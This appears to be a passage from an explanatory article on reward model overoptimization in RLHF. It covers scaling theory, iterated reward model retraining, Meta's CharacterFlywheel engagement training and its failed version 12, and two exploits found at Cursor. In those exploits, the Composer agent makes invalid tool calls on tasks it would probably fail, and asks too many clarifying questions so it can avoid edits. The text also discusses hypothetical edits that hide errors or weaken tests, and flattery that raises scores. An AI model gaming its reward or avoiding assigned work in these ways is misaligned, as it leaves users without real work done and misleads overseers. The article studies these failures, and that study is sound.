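More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons raised the true reward, while training four times on the same 2,000 didn't. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

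Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are suitable for a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful KL divergence only from 7 to 13, and the largest possible gain by 37%. Doubling the useful KL divergence takes roughly the square of the original number of comparisons.

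They tested this with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, trained on labels without noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $M$ itself explained only 57%. The tests therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth more firmly than they support the exact formula.

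The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. Its ideal reward model gives each reply the average true reward that the data imply, so it never overrates unfamiliar replies as a group. The tests also covered only selecting or reweighting replies from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the KL limit of 13 doesn't apply directly to PPO.

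Performance still peaks and then falls when there is no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods such as DPO, which learn directly from comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for a particular curve.

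### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The engineer can also collect new ratings as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues worked out what this could achieve if each of $k$ rounds covers a distance $d/k$ and ends with a new reward model:

$$R(d)=d\left(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\right)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. In the example with β = 0.2, four rounds would raise the best true reward from 1.5 to 5.9. This assumes that each new reward model is as good around its own starting point as the first one, and that the distances add up.

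Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found smaller gains when they ran four rounds. In each round, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters to judge replies to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the trained reward models had 70 or 160 million. Retraining brought predicted and true rewards closer together, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

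Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, which gave later reward models both more data and newer data. Newer data also helped without the added quantity, since reward models trained only on the latest comparisons did much better than the first. At a KL divergence above about 200, the true reward fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth with either choice of data.

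It was also safest to start each round from the original policy and train it against the new reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average true reward in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Averaging the parameters of newer and older policies helped, but the worst runs still did not recover.

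This is awkward for a live system, which usually continues from the policy in service to keep each update small. If that policy already exploits the old reward model, it is a bad starting point for a small update. But Wolf and colleagues trained well past the peak in the first round, so an operator who stops earlier may avoid the problem.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes another option, combining several reward models. In the four-round tests, averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds so far was no better than using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, averaging did nearly as well as pooling all the data.

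### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat model

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that retrained its reward models in this way. Meta's model plays characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025 and released the last eight to the public over about nine months. The paper describes the same trade-off as the theory, in which steps must be large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting.

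1. The team collects conversations from the version in service and filters them for privacy, safety and variety.
2. Trained annotators compare pairs of replies and pick the more engaging one.
3. These comparisons train new reward models.
4. The team trains a new version from Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion parameters, first on selected replies and then by reinforcement learning against a reward model.
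5. It checks the new version with reward models, human raters and automatic measures of faults such as needless refusals.
6. In a seven-day live test, typically 10% of traffic goes to the new version and 10% to the current one.

The live tests measured the breadth and depth of engagement. *Breadth* is the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all. *Depth* is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Depth alone could mislead, because it rises if the least active users leave. Seven of the eight public versions improved on the baseline in both measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

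The team also tested each reward model on the next batch of annotators' choices, collected four to six weeks later. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Annotators judged either stored conversations or ones they were having themselves.

| Latest training data (2024) | Stored, same batch | Stored, next batch | Own chats, same batch | Own chats, next batch |
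|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 50.3 |
| 18 October | 72.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| 18 November | 72.5 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 54.6 |

Adding the next batch to the training data restored the accuracy. The drop may come partly from changes in users' requests or in the questions put to annotators, as well as from the new policy. But during policy training, the reward model has to score replies from a policy that nobody has rated yet, so the lower figures are probably closer to its accuracy at that point. A reward model this weak can still move the policy in roughly the right direction on average, which would explain why moderate updates usually worked.

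### The failed release

Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%, although its win rate on user traffic had suggested it would do very well. Meta's win rate is the share of prompts for which a reward model rates the new version's reply above the old one's. Successful versions had win rates of 50 to 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from Meta's own testers and annotators.

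Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations behind the reward model. They now treat an unusually high win rate, or a large gap between the two win rates, as a warning. They aim for a win rate of about 60% and keep it below 65%. Versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit and improved engagement again.

The limit is based on one failure, and Meta didn't test whether another version at 68% would also have failed. Limiting predicted gain does have some independent support. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked far more alike when compared by predicted reward than by KL divergence, so a limit on predicted gain may carry over between training methods better than a limit on KL divergence.

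Version 12 also used many more emojis. The team later tried to stop this kind of drift by hiding emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and correcting the reward model doesn't remove behavior that the training prompts encourage.

### Engagement is not benefit

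Meta's measures record what users do, not whether it is good for them. Someone who gets useful advice in five minutes and goes to see a friend counts for less than someone who stays up all night chatting. A perfect reward model for engagement would allow larger steps towards more engagement, even when that engagement harms the user. The seven-day tests would also miss harm that takes months to appear.

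Meta tracked safety violations and several faults separately, and some became much less common. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Other abilities got worse, though someone chatting with a fictional character might never notice. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from, and its score on one programming test fell from 86.0% to 66.6%.

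*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests learning from users' implicit feedback, such as closing the tab or asking for another answer, because paid raters may not want the same things as users. It warns that reinforcement learning is likely to exploit such signals. Meta found several exploitable weaknesses. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and seldom gave one to an early clarifying question. A reward model trained on thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over questions. The GPT-4o update had used the same kind of rating as a reward, but Meta used its models of these signals only to help choose training examples.

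### Two exploits at Cursor

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on rewards derived from users' behaviour, and Jackson and colleagues describe two ways the policy exploited those rewards.

At first, Cursor discarded every example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for a discarded example. A real attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p-1$, so an invalid call has a higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

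The other exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could put off a risky edit by asking a clarifying question. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too much. Without a correction, the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

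In both cases, doing nothing useful was the safe choice. That suits Cursor's edit predictor, which should often show nothing, but it leads an agent with an assigned task to avoid difficult work.

### What live users would catch

Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are more likely in live training but harder to get away with. A policy that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempted exploit is in effect a bug report. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

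That condition is itself in doubt, because exploits exist where the reward fails to capture what users want. The two cases are also weak evidence for the claim. Users probably disliked the broken calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the complaints never reached the training. Cursor discovered the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate, not through a wave of complaints, and each question may have seemed reasonable to the person who received it.

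Users are good at catching faults that immediately stop their work, such as an agent that won't edit or code that won't run. They are less likely to notice an edit that hides an error message, weakens a test or leaves a security hole. Suppose hiding error messages raises the share of edits that users keep from 70% to 72%, but one such edit in 1,000 causes a serious failure three months later. Cursor receives most feedback within an hour, so the reward includes the two-point gain but not the failure.

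Some exploits would please users. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes verbose, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. A programmer who can't check an explanation may prefer a confident one. Cursor also counts dissatisfied follow-up messages, but that number falls both when users are happier and when they give up without complaining.

An exploit that goes unnoticed for a week may also be hard to remove. If each version continues from the last, restoring good behaviour may be as difficult as Wolf and colleagues found it for overoptimized policies.

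To catch what users miss, Cursor could have experts review a random sample of edits and trace later failures back to the edits that caused them. Cursor would have to keep some of these checks out of the reward, because the model could learn to exploit them too.
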